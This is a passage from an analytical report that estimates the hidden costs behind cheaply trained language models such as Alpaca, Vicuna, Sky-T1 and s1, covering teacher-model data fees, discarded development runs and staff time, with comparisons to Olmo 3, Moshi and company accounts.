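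Even the $4,500 cost of DeepScaleR depended on earlier training by DeepSeek, whose base model had already learned from R1's worked solutions and scored 28.8 per cent before Luo and colleagues began. They also saved time by limiting the length of the model's attempts at first and raising the limit in stages. They estimated that following DeepSeek's own procedure directly would have taken at least 70,000 A100-hours, which would cost about $83,000 at the same hourly price.

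*Tina* (Wang, Asilis and colleagues, 2025) gives the most instructive cost accounts of the group because it reports several totals and explains each one. The team started from the same base model as DeepScaleR and used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. They rented two modest GPUs at about $1 per GPU-hour. Their headline cost of $9 covers training up to step 450, where the best version of the model appeared, and testing that one version.

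Finding that step 450 was the best place to stop cost $31, because the team had to finish the run and test every saved version. The team also had to train five main models, for $275, to find out which set of training problems worked best. All the experiments in the paper cost $526, including $130 for testing. So $9 is the cost of repeating the work for someone who already knows which problems to use and when to stop, and $526, 58 times as much, is the closest figure to a development cost. Even the $526 leaves out staff time, and Wang and colleagues avoided a costly search for good settings by borrowing them from earlier projects.

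Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Model, Big Logic*, reported a "total training cost" of $7,800 for VibeThinker-1.5B, made by the Chinese company Weibo. That is about 3,900 hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, at $2 an hour. "Total" is misleading, because the figure covers supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but leaves out staff, development runs and the training examples that the company generated itself. Xu and colleagues compare it with the $294,000 that DeepSeek spent on training R1 after the base model was finished, which is the right part of R1's cost to use.

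The model was much better than the cheap models from the start of the year. It scored 74.4 per cent on the 2025 AIME, ahead of the original R1 at 70.0. Xu and colleagues averaged the score over 64 attempts per problem, which makes it steadier than a score from a single pass through the 30 questions. The model was weaker on GPQA Diamond, where it scored 46.7 against R1's 71.5. Sky-T1 and s1 had a milder form of the same weakness, and Xu and colleagues suggest that a small model may have less room for broad knowledge.

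The reports from 2026 tend to state more clearly what their totals include. *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* gives $84 for supervised fine-tuning and $184 for reinforcement learning, and states that both figures exclude discarded development runs and the final evaluation. *R2-Write* lists $133 in fees for building its dataset and less than $5 for evaluation, separately from its 620 GPU-hours. At the A100 price in *DRT*, those hours would add about $1,370, so the fees were a small part of the total cost. *CantoneseLLM v2* reports 1,697 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning without failed attempts and 2,472 with them.

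*DRT* presents its $13,200 as an "end-to-end" cost. The sum includes $670 for the teacher and the cost of both training stages, which is much more than NovaSky counted, but it covers only the pipeline that produced the reported model, not development runs or staff. The project also put a value on cheaper use. Answering a million requests took 40.2 A100-hours, compared with 186.4 for the comparison model, so the training would pay for itself after about 41 million requests. Budget forcing, by contrast, makes every answer more expensive without changing the cost of training.

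### What the four landmark figures include

People still quote the published training costs of Alpaca, Vicuna, Sky-T1 and s1, but the figures are less comparable than they look. In the table below, "counted" means the published figure includes the item. "Free" means the team could get the item without paying for it, so leaving it out doesn't understate what the team itself spent. "Omitted" means the item used money, computing or working time that the figure leaves out.

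Some entries are judgement calls. Sky-T1's teacher counts as omitted because running it took GPU time, although its weights were free. The s1 teacher counts as free because, according to Kowatek, Google offered free access up to a daily limit, and this assumes that the team stayed within it. Data work covers writing, checking, cleaning and selecting the examples, including any fees for other models that helped. The base models are free only in the sense that the money to develop them had already been spent.

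| | Alpaca | Vicuna-13B | Sky-T1 | s1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published figure | under $600 | about $300 | under $450 | about $20 |
| Final run | counted | counted | counted | counted |
| Teacher | counted | free | omitted | free |
| Data work | omitted | omitted | omitted | omitted |
| Development runs | omitted | omitted | omitted | omitted |
| Staff | omitted | omitted | omitted | omitted |
| Base model | free | free | free | free |

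## Teacher and data costs reconstructed from published counts and prices

The teacher and data costs missing from the Vicuna, Sky-T1 and s1 figures can often be estimated from the number of examples requested, the tokens in each and the token price. The teams published at least some of these counts but no token prices, so each price is assumed to be what the teacher model's provider charged the public at the time.

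### A test on Alpaca

Alpaca is a good test of the method because Taori and colleagues reported their bill, which was under $500 for 52,000 examples. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) reports that these examples averaged about 20 tokens per instruction and 65 per answer, which comes to about 4.4 million tokens for the whole dataset. At $20 per million tokens, the assumed price of text-davinci-003 in March 2023, that would cost about $88.

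This is less than a fifth of $500. Most of the gap probably comes from text that never reached the dataset. OpenAI also charged for the prompts, which included sample tasks. The team reduced this cost by asking for 20 instructions per request, according to the project's code page, *stanford alpaca*. At that rate, 52,000 examples need at least 2,600 requests, and if each prompt had 1,000 tokens, the prompts would add $52. That leaves up to $360 for discarded instructions and trial requests, or less if the bill was well under $500.

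The tokens in a finished dataset give only a minimum cost, and the actual bill can be several times higher. The number of requests, which the s1 team published, is a much better starting point for an estimate.

### s1: most of the money for choosing

Muennighoff and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental answer 59,029 questions, with an average of 3,600 tokens of reasoning each. They dropped the questions on which the Gemini service had returned errors, leaving 54,116, and then the badly formatted ones, leaving 51,581. Two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, attempted the rest, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each attempt with a reference answer. The team removed every question that either Qwen model had solved, since it might be too easy to be useful, leaving 24,496.

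Claude also sorted questions by subject, using a standard classification of mathematics that extends to some of the sciences. The team took 384 examples from sources it considered especially good. A program chose the rest by repeatedly picking a subject at random and then a question within it, strongly favouring questions with long reasoning. The team treated length as a sign of difficulty.

The paper doesn't give the length of the Qwen attempts or of Claude's replies, so these lengths also have to be assumed. The low estimate below uses short texts and low prices, and the high estimate uses longer texts and higher prices.

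| Step | Low assumptions | High assumptions | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini answers 59,029 questions | 4,100 tokens each, $0.40 per million | 4,100 tokens each, $3.50 per million | $97 | $847 |
| Qwen models attempt 51,581 questions each | 600 tokens per attempt, $0.20 per million | 1,000 tokens per attempt, $0.80 per million | $12 | $83 |
| Claude grades the attempts | 103,162 attempts, 1,200 tokens in and 100 out, half price | 154,743 attempts, 2,000 tokens in and 300 out | $263 | $1,625 |
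| Claude sorts questions by subject | 24,496 questions, 500 tokens in and 10 out, half price | 51,581 questions, 1,000 tokens in and 50 out | $20 | $193 |
| **Total** | | | **$392** | **$2,748** |

The 4,100 tokens are the 3,600 tokens of reasoning plus an assumed 500 for the written solution. The experimental Gemini model had no price of its own, so the low estimate uses the price of the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the high estimate uses the price Google charged later in 2025 for its successor's reasoning. Claude's full price is $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and Anthropic halved it for customers who could wait up to a day. The high estimate also includes a third round of grading, because the selection program checked whether Gemini had answered certain questions correctly.

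The final run cost $20 to $50, so the data probably cost at least eight times as much as the training, and possibly more than a hundred times as much. About 70 per cent of each estimate is for Claude, mostly for deciding which questions to discard. Pricing only the 1,000 training examples would leave out nearly all of the data cost, because they contain 4.7 million tokens, which would cost less than $2 at the low Gemini price.

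If the team stayed within Gemini's free daily limit, it may have paid nothing for the first row. The other three rows would still come to between $300 and $1,900. Free access can also be slow. At 1,500 requests a day, for example, one account would need about 39 days to get through the questions.

### Sky-T1: the missing rejection rate

NovaSky trained Sky-T1 on about 10,000 mathematics problems, 5,000 programming problems, and 1,000 science problems and puzzles, and rounds the total up to 17,000. The science problems and puzzles came from another project, STILL-2. The teacher model QwQ wrote solutions to the rest, and GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, rewrote them in a standard format. NovaSky discarded the solutions that failed its checks.

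At least for programming, NovaSky seems to have checked the solutions after GPT-4o-mini rewrote them. On one set of problems, only about 25 per cent of QwQ's solutions passed when the checker treated the last block of code as the answer. After rewriting, more than 90 per cent passed. GPT-4o-mini therefore had to rewrite the solutions that NovaSky later rejected as well as those it kept.

NovaSky didn't publish how many solutions QwQ generated, how long they were or what share were kept, so the cost of running QwQ and the total cost of rewriting the solutions can't be computed. Only the rewriting cost per solution can be estimated. If a solution had 4,000 tokens before and after rewriting, and GPT-4o-mini cost $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, rewriting 1,000 solutions cost $3.

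The company Bespoke Labs repeated the recipe two weeks later with DeepSeek's R1 as the teacher, and its results give some idea of the rejection rate. *Bespoke-Stratos* reports that NovaSky's checking program kept 25 per cent of R1's mathematics solutions. The program often rejected solutions because it failed to find the answer in the text. Using GPT-4o-mini as the checker raised the share kept to 73 per cent. If NovaSky kept between 25 and 73 per cent of QwQ's solutions, it needed between 13,700 and 40,000 to end up with 10,000, and rewriting them all cost about $40 to $120. But QwQ is a different model, and its share could lie outside that range.

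Bespoke Labs also reports on its dataset page, *stratos r1*, that generating a dataset of the same size with R1 cost $800 and took an hour and a half. That is 4.7 cents per example kept, and the total is nearly twice the $450 that NovaSky reported for training. QwQ was a much smaller model than R1 and should have been cheaper to run, so the $800 is a better guide to the price of an improved version of the dataset than to NovaSky's own costs.

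### Whether the spending mattered

Muennighoff and colleagues trained the same base model on different sets of examples to test whether 1,000 picked at random worked as well as the selected ones. If so, the money spent on Claude would have been wasted.

| Training examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Selected 1,000 | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| Random 1,000 | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
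| 1,000 chosen only for variety | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

The model trained on 1,000 randomly chosen examples solved four fewer of the 30 AIME problems than the model trained on the selected examples. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from 3 to 27 percentage points, so selection probably helped, but the benefit could have been small or very large. The interval comes from resampling the test questions, so it doesn't account for how the score might change with another random 1,000 or a second training run on the same examples. The model trained on the selected examples also scored higher on the other two tests, but by margins that could be due to chance.

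Training on all 59,000 examples solved one more AIME problem than training on the selected 1,000. The interval for that difference runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better, so the result doesn't establish which training set is better. The larger run took 394 GPU-hours instead of 7, a difference of about $970 at $2.50 per GPU-hour. The selection cost an estimated $300 to $1,900. The s1 team had already collected all the answers, so it may have saved little or nothing by choosing among them, but people who later train on the 1,000 examples do save money.

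Changing the teacher seems to have been much better value. A week after releasing s1, the team used R1 to generate new solutions to the same 1,000 questions and trained s1.1 on them. The score on AIME 2025 rose from 26.7 to 50.0 per cent, or from 8 problems to 15. At the rate Bespoke Labs paid, 1,000 solutions from R1 would cost about $47.

This test also had only 30 problems. A rough 95 per cent interval for the gain, treating the two scores as independent, runs from about zero to 47 points. The gain was just two problems on AIME 2024, two percentage points on MATH500 and four on GPQA Diamond, but scores rose on all four tests. The team also tried Claude 3.7 as the teacher, and the resulting model did worse than the one trained on R1's solutions.

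The results from Bespoke Labs support the idea that R1 was the better teacher. Its 32-billion-parameter model scored 63.3 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 43.3 for Sky-T1, and did much better at programming. The new checker may explain some of the improvement, because it kept correct solutions that the old one would have thrown away.

NovaSky first trained on 3,000 to 4,000 mathematics problems from STILL-2, which raised the AIME 2024 score from 16.7 to 43.3 per cent. Adding programming problems lowered it to 36.7. NovaSky then added harder problems of both kinds, which brought the score back to 43.3 and made the model better at programming. Overall, the 13,000 or so examples added after the first stage did not improve the AIME score.

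### What Vicuna's conversations would have cost

The Vicuna team took roughly 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT. To get similar ones without ShareGPT, it would have had to send messages to ChatGPT's model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, and pay for the replies.

Zhao and colleagues measured a slightly larger ShareGPT collection, in which conversations averaged 3.51 exchanges, each with 94 tokens from the user and 348 from the chatbot. At those lengths, 70,000 conversations contain 109 million tokens, which would cost $218 at an assumed price of $2 per million.

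This is too low, because the model has no memory between requests. Every new message has to include the whole conversation so far, and the customer pays for it again. If each exchange has $u$ tokens from the user and $c$ from the chatbot, a conversation of $n$ exchanges is billed for

$$T = (u + c)\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens. With the average values, that is about 3,500 tokens per conversation, or $490 for all 70,000.

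Even $490 is probably too low. The bill grows roughly with the square of a conversation's length, so a few very long conversations cost far more than the average suggests. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023) examines another copy of the ShareGPT data, in which about a third of the conversations had more than ten messages and some had more than 700. But GPT-3.5-Turbo could handle only about 4,100 tokens at a time, so no request could cost more than 0.8 cents. At 3.51 exchanges per conversation, the whole collection would cost at most about $2,000.

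Adding the estimated $500 to $2,000 for Vicuna's conversations would raise its reported cost from $300 to between $800 and $2,300, above Alpaca's $600. The conversations would have cost at least $4,900 with Alpaca's teacher, which cost ten times as much per token.

These estimates cover only the chatbot's replies. Users also supplied about 23 million tokens, or roughly 17 million words. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, suggest a deliberately low price for human writing, based on 30 words a minute at $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At that rate, the users' messages would have taken about 9,700 hours to write and cost $37,000. Users probably pasted in a lot of this text, which would lower the estimate, but including the time they spent thinking of what to ask would raise it.

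### What an example costs

The price of synthetic (model-written) examples varies widely with their length and the choice of teacher. For *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025), Goel, Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to write 100 short news stories for each of 8,860 headlines. The 200 million tokens cost about $120, or around a hundredth of a cent per story.

Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments*, generated conversations in which an assistant uses software tools on a user's behalf. The teacher was GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, and the conversations cost 1.5 cents each, including rejected ones, or $75 for 5,000. They also quote a GPT-4 price about 13 times higher per token, at which the same 5,000 conversations would cost $1,000.

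*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison with human work. It prices preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same request and a label for the better one. A synthetic pair cost about 1 cent for general helpfulness and 2 cents for summaries, including the writing by one model and 32 judgements by another. The paper used a price of $1.30 for a human pair, based on what an earlier project had paid its crowdworkers.

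| Example | Price each |
|---|---:|
| Short news story by GPT-4o-mini, 2025 | $0.0001 |
| Alpaca instruction and answer, 2023 | under $0.01 |
| Synthetic preference pair, 2026 | $0.01 to $0.02 |
| Synthetic tool-use conversation, 2026 | $0.015 |
| Worked solution by R1, 2025 | $0.047 |
| s1 example, with the cost of selection | $0.39 to $2.75 |
| Human preference pair, 2026 estimate | $1.30 |

An s1 example can cost as much as a human preference pair because the price includes 58 answers that the team didn't use.

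With $1,000, Banerjee and colleagues could have bought 769 human pairs or about 98,000 synthetic helpfulness pairs. They trained three small models on each kind of data at equal cost and had another model judge the results. Synthetic data did at least as well as human data at every budget up to $1,000, and most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars. It took $13,000 of human data for two of the three models to beat their best synthetic result on helpfulness, and even then none did so on summaries.

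An AI judge might favour data labelled by another AI. Banerjee and colleagues compared the judge with two human annotators and found that it agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other. But this check covered only 50 comparisons per task, and both annotators were co-authors of the paper. Even so, the price gap is so wide that only a strong bias in the judge would reverse the result for someone with a few hundred dollars. Gains from adding synthetic data levelled off early, so a team with a large budget might still want human data.

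### The human labour behind the data

Kandpal and Raffel argue that AI companies' accounts leave out most of the work behind their models, because hardly any of the people who wrote the training text were paid. They estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the training data of 64 language models from scratch. At the low wage and the typing speed they assumed, the data would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training for most of the models, and 6,000 times as much for DeepSeek-V3. To check how low their rates are, they used them to price the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and got about $86,000, while its fifteenth edition actually cost $32 million to produce.

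This is an argument about what companies ought to pay. It is weaker as an estimate of what the data is worth, since nobody would commission a copy of the web at any wage, and people wrote most of the web for other reasons. For the fine-tuning projects, it is a useful reminder that even "synthetic" datasets contain a lot of human work. A model wrote the reasoning in s1's dataset, but people first wrote good problems for it to solve, including 182 from Stanford's doctoral qualifying exams in probability, with handwritten solutions, and tens of thousands from mathematics competitions.

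### The one-time cost

One reasonable reply to all these estimates is that data can be reused. Goel and colleagues left the $120 for news stories out of their table of training costs because the data "only incurs a one-time cost". The omitted $120 is more than the training costs they counted, about $19 for one of their two models and $16 for the other, but anyone who downloads the stories can train on them without paying it.

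The same goes for the data that the Alpaca, Sky-T1 and s1 teams released, but not for Vicuna's conversations.

A released dataset may not stay worth reusing for long. Bespoke Labs could have used NovaSky's 17,000 examples for free, but spent $800 on new ones because a better teacher model had just come out. The s1 team replaced every answer in its own dataset after a week but kept the 1,000 questions, which were the expensive part.

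## Failed and exploratory runs in project logs and company accounts

How much the omitted development runs would add to each of the four reported costs depends on the ratio of the project's total training computation to that of its final run. The Alpaca and Vicuna announcements contain too little information to estimate this ratio. The s1 paper and the Sky-T1 post each describe several other runs, which is enough to estimate a minimum.

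### The other runs behind s1 and Sky-T1

The runs that Muennighoff and colleagues used to check their choice of 1,000 examples took far more computing than the final run. The run on 59,000 examples took 394 GPU-hours. If the final run and the three other 1,000-example runs took 7 GPU-hours each, all five runs took 422 GPU-hours, about 60 times as much as the final run alone. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the five runs would cost $1,055 and the final run about $18.

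The figure of 60 rests almost entirely on one run. Without the 59,000-example run, it would be about four. (It would be slightly more than four, because one of the small sets consisted of the examples with the longest reasoning, which take longer to train on.)

The paper's appendices mention further runs. In one, the team limited training examples to 4,096 tokens, which truncated 74 per cent of them. The resulting model used about three times as many tokens per AIME problem and scored 30 per cent instead of 50. The team also trained two models to follow a limit on reasoning stated in the prompt, one in tokens and one in steps. The first couldn't count its tokens reliably, and the second wrote longer steps when allowed fewer. The other runs produced at least one earlier version of s1, s1.1, and a version trained on Claude 3.7's outputs. If each of these six runs took 7 GPU-hours, they would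 add about $105.

The runs mentioned in the s1 paper cost roughly $1,160 in total. The true total is probably higher, since researchers rarely write up unsuccessful runs. Muennighoff and colleagues kept 90 older AIME problems for development, which suggests that they compared more versions than they describe.

Some of their tests must have used a lot of computing too. In one, the model retried each problem until its solution came in below a length limit. At the strictest limit this took an average of 655 attempts per problem, or nearly 20,000 solutions for the 30 AIME problems. This counts as evaluation, which the $20 also leaves out.

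NovaSky gave no GPU-hours for Sky-T1's other runs, but they can be roughly estimated from the final run, which took about 9 GPU-hours per 1,000 examples. At that rate, the team's first 32-billion-parameter run, on 3,000 to 4,000 mathematics problems, would have taken about 30 GPU-hours. The next run added programming problems, which lowered the mathematics score. If it added 5,000, the number in the final dataset, it would have taken about 75 to 80 GPU-hours.

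Before these runs, the team had tried models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Training a 14-billion-parameter model on programming problems raised its LiveCodeBench score only from 42.6 to 46.3 per cent, and the small models often produced repetitive text. Training computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so one run at each size on all 17,000 examples would have taken about 100 GPU-hours in total.

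Altogether, the runs in NovaSky's post would come to about 360 GPU-hours, or $1,070 at the price the team used. That is 2.4 times the GPU-hours of its final run, compared with at least 60 times for s1. The s1 multiple is so high mainly because the final run was so small. The s1 team's known development runs used about 460 GPU-hours, about twice the roughly 210 used by NovaSky's.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

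A published paper shows only the runs its authors chose to mention. The fullest count of everything a team ran is for Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation. The models have 7 or 32 billion parameters, and each size has an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Think version, which reasons at length first. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* reports that 82.2 per cent of the training GPU-hours went to development.

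The paper also divides the hours by stage, so readers can calculate run-equivalents for each. Mid-training continues pretraining on a smaller, more carefully chosen body of text. Preference optimization trains the model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely.

| Stage | GPU-hours, final runs | GPU-hours, all runs | Run-equivalents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
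| Pretraining | 1,284,762 | 4,074,452 | 3.2 |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 62,183 | 2,481,054 | 39.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21,293 | 299,635 | 14.1 |
| Preference optimization | 1,947 | 67,269 | 34.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 115,142 | 1,412,630 | 12.3 |
| **Whole project** | **1,485,329** | **8,335,040** | **5.6** |

Pretraining has the lowest multiple because its runs are too large to repeat often. The final pretraining run for the larger model took about 1.05 million GPU-hours. Repeating it would have used three times as many GPU-hours as all the development runs for supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization combined, so the team had to test its ideas on much smaller runs. A final preference-optimization run, by contrast, took at most 775 GPU-hours, so the team could evaluate many candidate approaches at close to full size. Every stage also has its own data and settings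 to choose, however short its final run is.

A stage can have a high multiple and still use a small part of the budget. Pretraining and mid-training accounted for 76 per cent of all development hours, and supervised fine-tuning for 4 per cent.

The difference in dollars can still be large. The supervised fine-tuning run for the larger Instruct model took 647 GPU-hours, which would cost about $1,600 at $2.50 per GPU-hour. The institute could have announced that price as accurately as NovaSky announced $450. All the project's supervised fine-tuning runs would cost about $750,000 at the same rate, although that total covers both sizes and both versions, including long training on worked reasoning.

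The multiple of 14 for supervised fine-tuning also depends on which runs count as final. The 21,293 hours counted as final cover five runs, two of which the team merged into one model. The whole stage used 33 times as many hours as the longest of the five.

The count leaves out about 4.9 million hours on AMD GPUs that the team used to generate training data. Those GPUs are slower, so their hours can't simply be added to the others. The count does include idle time. During reinforcement learning, the GPUs that updated the model sat idle about three quarters of the time while others generated its attempts. A rental company would charge for those hours, so GPU-hours are a better basis for cost than energy or arithmetic operations.

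In an earlier project focused on pretraining, some of the same researchers had found that development took about half the computation, for a total of about two run-equivalents. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* attributes the increase to the extra stages, each with its own cycle of experiments. Sky-T1 and s1 had only supervised fine-tuning, so the figure of 14 run-equivalents for that stage is a closer comparison than the overall 5.6.

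### New designs need more attempts

Moshi, a model that can listen and speak in real time, shows how much the multiple depends on the novelty of the work. The French lab Kyutai developed it over nine months and shared its logs with outside researchers. López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, found that training the final models used less than 4 per cent of the computation, which implies that the whole project used more than 25 times as much as the final training.

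Moshi has several separately trained parts. Its text model, which is of a fairly standard kind, used about 6.5 run-equivalents, while its main speech model, which had no established design to copy, used about 40.

Designing the system and searching for good settings took 71 per cent of the computation. Debugging and failed runs took almost 14 per cent, more than three times as much as training the final models did. López-Rauhut and colleagues counted a run as failed only if its result was too poor even to help the team choose settings.

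Another 11 per cent went to safety analyses and ablation experiments. Kyutai needed many of the ablations to justify its choices in a paper. The 59,000-example run for s1 had a similar purpose, and a team that only wanted a working model could have skipped it.

Counting runs gives a poor estimate of the cost. Kyutai logged 3,534 runs for the more innovative parts of the system, but 13 per cent of the runs in the study used nearly 89 per cent of the computation, so hundreds of failed tests can cost less than one long successful run. López-Rauhut and colleagues warn that their quantities apply only to Moshi, but the gap between 6.5 and 40 is informative because it arose within one project.

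By this standard, the cheap university models belong nearer the lower end. Their teams mostly used a known method, fine-tuning someone else's finished model on a teacher model's answers, but they still had to find out which examples to use.

### Two small projects with fuller accounts

Olmo 3 and Moshi used millions of dollars' worth of computing, and a project costing hundreds of dollars may not follow the same pattern. The code-completion project in *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* is closer in size. Its roughly 1,100 GPU-hours covered 554 jobs, of which 427 were completed evaluations and 35 were completed training runs. The other 92 failed, or the team cancelled or replaced them.

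The 640 GPU-hours of training equal 80 fine-tuning runs at the average of 8 GPU-hours each. That count is too high for the main model, whose training run probably took longer than 8 GPU-hours, because the average includes many short runs on smaller models and small datasets.

Some of the exploration saves money for later teams. Training on 50,000 examples worked nearly as well as training on 100,000, and the team proposes a reduced recipe at roughly half the total cost. The team also used four runs to test two methods that learn from pairs of good and bad completions. One did about as well as supervised fine-tuning, and the other made the models much worse than they were before training.

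A study from Emory University reports the cost of the final run separately from that of the other runs, which is rare. In *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction*, Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Google model to read reports of head scans and classify any bleeding in the brain as recent, old or mixed. On 100 test reports, their best model was statistically indistinguishable from GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that had labelled its training data.

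That model took 1.65 GPU-hours to train and cost $1.17. The team trained 20 models in total, which took 95 GPU-hours and cost $67.32, about 58 times as much. Both costs are low because they assume that the hospital owns its GPU and uses it for 4,000 hours a year, but a different hourly price would not change the ratio between them.

The team spent most of the $67 on a training method that it didn't recommend for this purpose. Ten of the models had a classification head, an added layer that gives a probability for each category. Training them took 86 of the 95 GPU-hours, and the longest run, at almost 22 hours, produced one of the worst models. Training the other ten, which wrote out their answers as text, took about 9.5 GPU-hours in total. A team that knew from the start to use text answers could have made all the other comparisons with fewer than six run-equivalents.

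The 20 runs were a planned comparison of two methods, two sources of data and five dataset sizes, and the $67 apparently includes no earlier trials or failures. So even an experiment in which every run worked as intended can cost 58 times as much as the run that produced the model a hospital would use.

Mansuri and colleagues also show how the choice of cost affects the decision to run the model locally. Doing so saves money on each report compared with paying OpenAI, but the hospital first has to recover the setup cost. Counting one run and $4.88 for labelling the training data, the hospital breaks even over three years at about 900 reports a year. That rises to about 10,500 reports a year when the cost of all 20 runs is included.

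### What companies spend besides final runs

Companies rarely publish logs, so outsiders have to work from financial accounts. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated the share of three companies' research computing that went to the final runs of released models. It used Epoch's earlier estimate for 2024 for OpenAI, and the spending that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed when they went public in January 2026.

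| Company | Research computing | Share for final runs | Implied run-equivalents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |

For MiniMax and Z.ai, the totals come from company documents, but Denain and Wu had to estimate the final runs. They started from the number of arithmetic operations needed to train each model, $F$, and calculated

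$$\text{cost} = \frac{F}{P \times u \times 3600} \times p$$

where $P$ is the most operations a GPU can do per second, $u$ is the fraction of that speed it achieves in practice, and $p$ is the price per GPU-hour. For pretraining and supervised fine-tuning they took $u$ to be between 0.15 and 0.35, and $p$ to be between $1.50 and $3.00. A run of $10^{24}$ operations on the GPUs they assumed would then cost anywhere from $1.2 million to $5.6 million. The shares are therefore much less certain than their decimal places suggest.

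One model can also change a company's share. Denain and Wu estimate that the final run of MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02 cost $18 million, with a range from $5 million to $51 million. That is about 40 per cent of the company's estimated spending on final runs. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 per cent, though this is too low because the total still includes the research that went into them. Z.ai's share may be too high because its reported total covers mainly computing bought from other companies and not the hardware it owns.

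The broad finding holds despite these problems. The share for final runs would exceed half only if the estimates were wrong by a factor of more than two for MiniMax, four for Z.ai and five for OpenAI.

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* cites the company estimates as support for its own figure of 82.2 per cent. The agreement is encouraging, but the two studies counted different things. A company's research computing includes basic research, unreleased models and the generation of training data. The Olmo 3 figure covers training runs for one model family and excludes data generation. Using carbon emissions as a proxy for computation allows both kinds of GPU to be counted. By that measure, final runs made up about 16 per cent of the Olmo 3 total with data generation included, which is still within the range for the companies.

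Denain and Wu also considered whether a company that follows others needs fewer experiments, since it can read their papers, train on their models' answers or benefit from knowing that something is possible. MiniMax's larger share for final runs fits this idea, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models. Z.ai's share doesn't fit, because it is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu acknowledge that three companies are too few to settle the question.

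DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 excludes research whose cost the company has not published. At Olmo 3's pretraining multiple of 3.2, V3's total development cost would be about $18 million, and at OpenAI's multiple of 10.4, it would be about $58 million. Neither is a good estimate, because Olmo 3's multiple comes from much smaller models and OpenAI's comes from a whole company. But they show that the excluded experiments could easily have cost more than the training run.

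The $294,000 for R1 excludes even more, because R1 starts from the finished V3 base model. Comparing R1 with a model trained from scratch requires adding at least the $5.6 million for V3, for a total of about $5.9 million.

### Applying the multiples to $450 and $50

Multiplying the landmark figures to account for failed and exploratory runs gives very different results depending on which project supplies the multiplier. At Olmo 3's 14 run-equivalents for supervised fine-tuning, Sky-T1's $450 becomes $6,300 and the $50 often quoted for s1 becomes $700. GPT4All is the closest in time and method to the cheap university models, and its team spent $800 on GPUs to get a model whose final run cost $100.

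| Source of the multiple | Run-equivalents | Applied to $450 | Applied to $50 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Moshi, text model | 6.5 | $2,925 | $325 |
| GPT4All | 8 | $3,600 | $400 |
| Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 14 | $6,300 | $700 |
| Moshi, main speech model | 40 | $18,000 | $2,000 |
| Radiology study | 58 | $26,100 | $2,900 |

For s1, multiplying the cost of the final run by 14 gives an estimate that is plainly too low. The five runs in its main comparison would have cost $1,055, and using the more accurate $20 for the final run would lower the estimate to $280. The multiple comes from a project with longer final runs, and the cost of exploration doesn't fall in proportion to the cost of the final run. The s1 team chose 1,000 examples partly to make training cheap, but it had to train on 59,000 to show that 1,000 were enough.

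For Sky-T1, $6,300 is possible but probably too high. It would mean about 2,100 GPU-hours, or 11 days of continuous use of the eight GPUs that trained the final model. The schedule allows for this, since Alibaba released the teacher model in November 2024 and NovaSky announced Sky-T1 in January. Sponsors also supported the team's computing, so it had less reason to economise. But the runs the team described account for only about $1,070, and it could build on the STILL-2 team's published recipe. A total between $1,100 and the GPT4All result of $3,600 seems more likely.

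The Olmo 3 team also had a harder job. It had to fit supervised fine-tuning into a longer sequence of stages, for two sizes and two versions. Because the institute had already put over a million GPU-hours into the base models, a small improvement justified many more runs. Students trying to get one model working can stop as soon as it is good enough.

These multiples come from teams that were inventing or comparing recipes. They roughly show how far development cost can exceed the cost of a final run, but they don't apply to the cost of repeating that run. Someone who downloads the s1 team's 1,000 examples and settings can start with the 7-GPU-hour run and skip the 394-GPU-hour comparison. If the first attempt fails because of a wrong setting or a full disk, a second costs another $18.

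## Staff time, and what it costs to repeat a published recipe

The published costs of Alpaca, Vicuna, Sky-T1 and s1 all leave out staff pay. Five doctoral students and three faculty members built Alpaca in under two months. The Vicuna announcement lists nine students and three advisors, and the s1 paper has ten authors. Estimating the cost of their work takes some guessing because a list of names doesn't include hours, but even a cautious estimate for Alpaca is many times its published $600.

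### The price of the students' time

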